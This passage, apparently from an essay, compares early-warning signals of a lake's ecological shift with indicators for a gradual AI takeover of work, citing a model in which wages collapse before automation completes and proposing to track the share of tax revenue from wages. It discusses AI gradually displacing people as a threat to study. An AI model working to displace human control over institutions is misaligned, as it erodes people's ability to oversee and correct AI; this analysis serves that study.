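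Familiar measures could even be misleading. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged the transition by wages would see good news until quite late, like the council that tested its lake for chlorophyll-a.

Kuiper and colleagues found a better signal in how the simulated lake's species affected one another. The food web became less stable before the water changed, mostly because of a few links between zooplankton, algae called diatoms and dead organic matter. A comparable measure for society would track how much institutions depend on people, for example by measuring the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Kuiper and colleagues caution that their measure does not show the distance to the threshold and means little without a baseline. For society, somebody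 would have to record that baseline while people still do most of the work.
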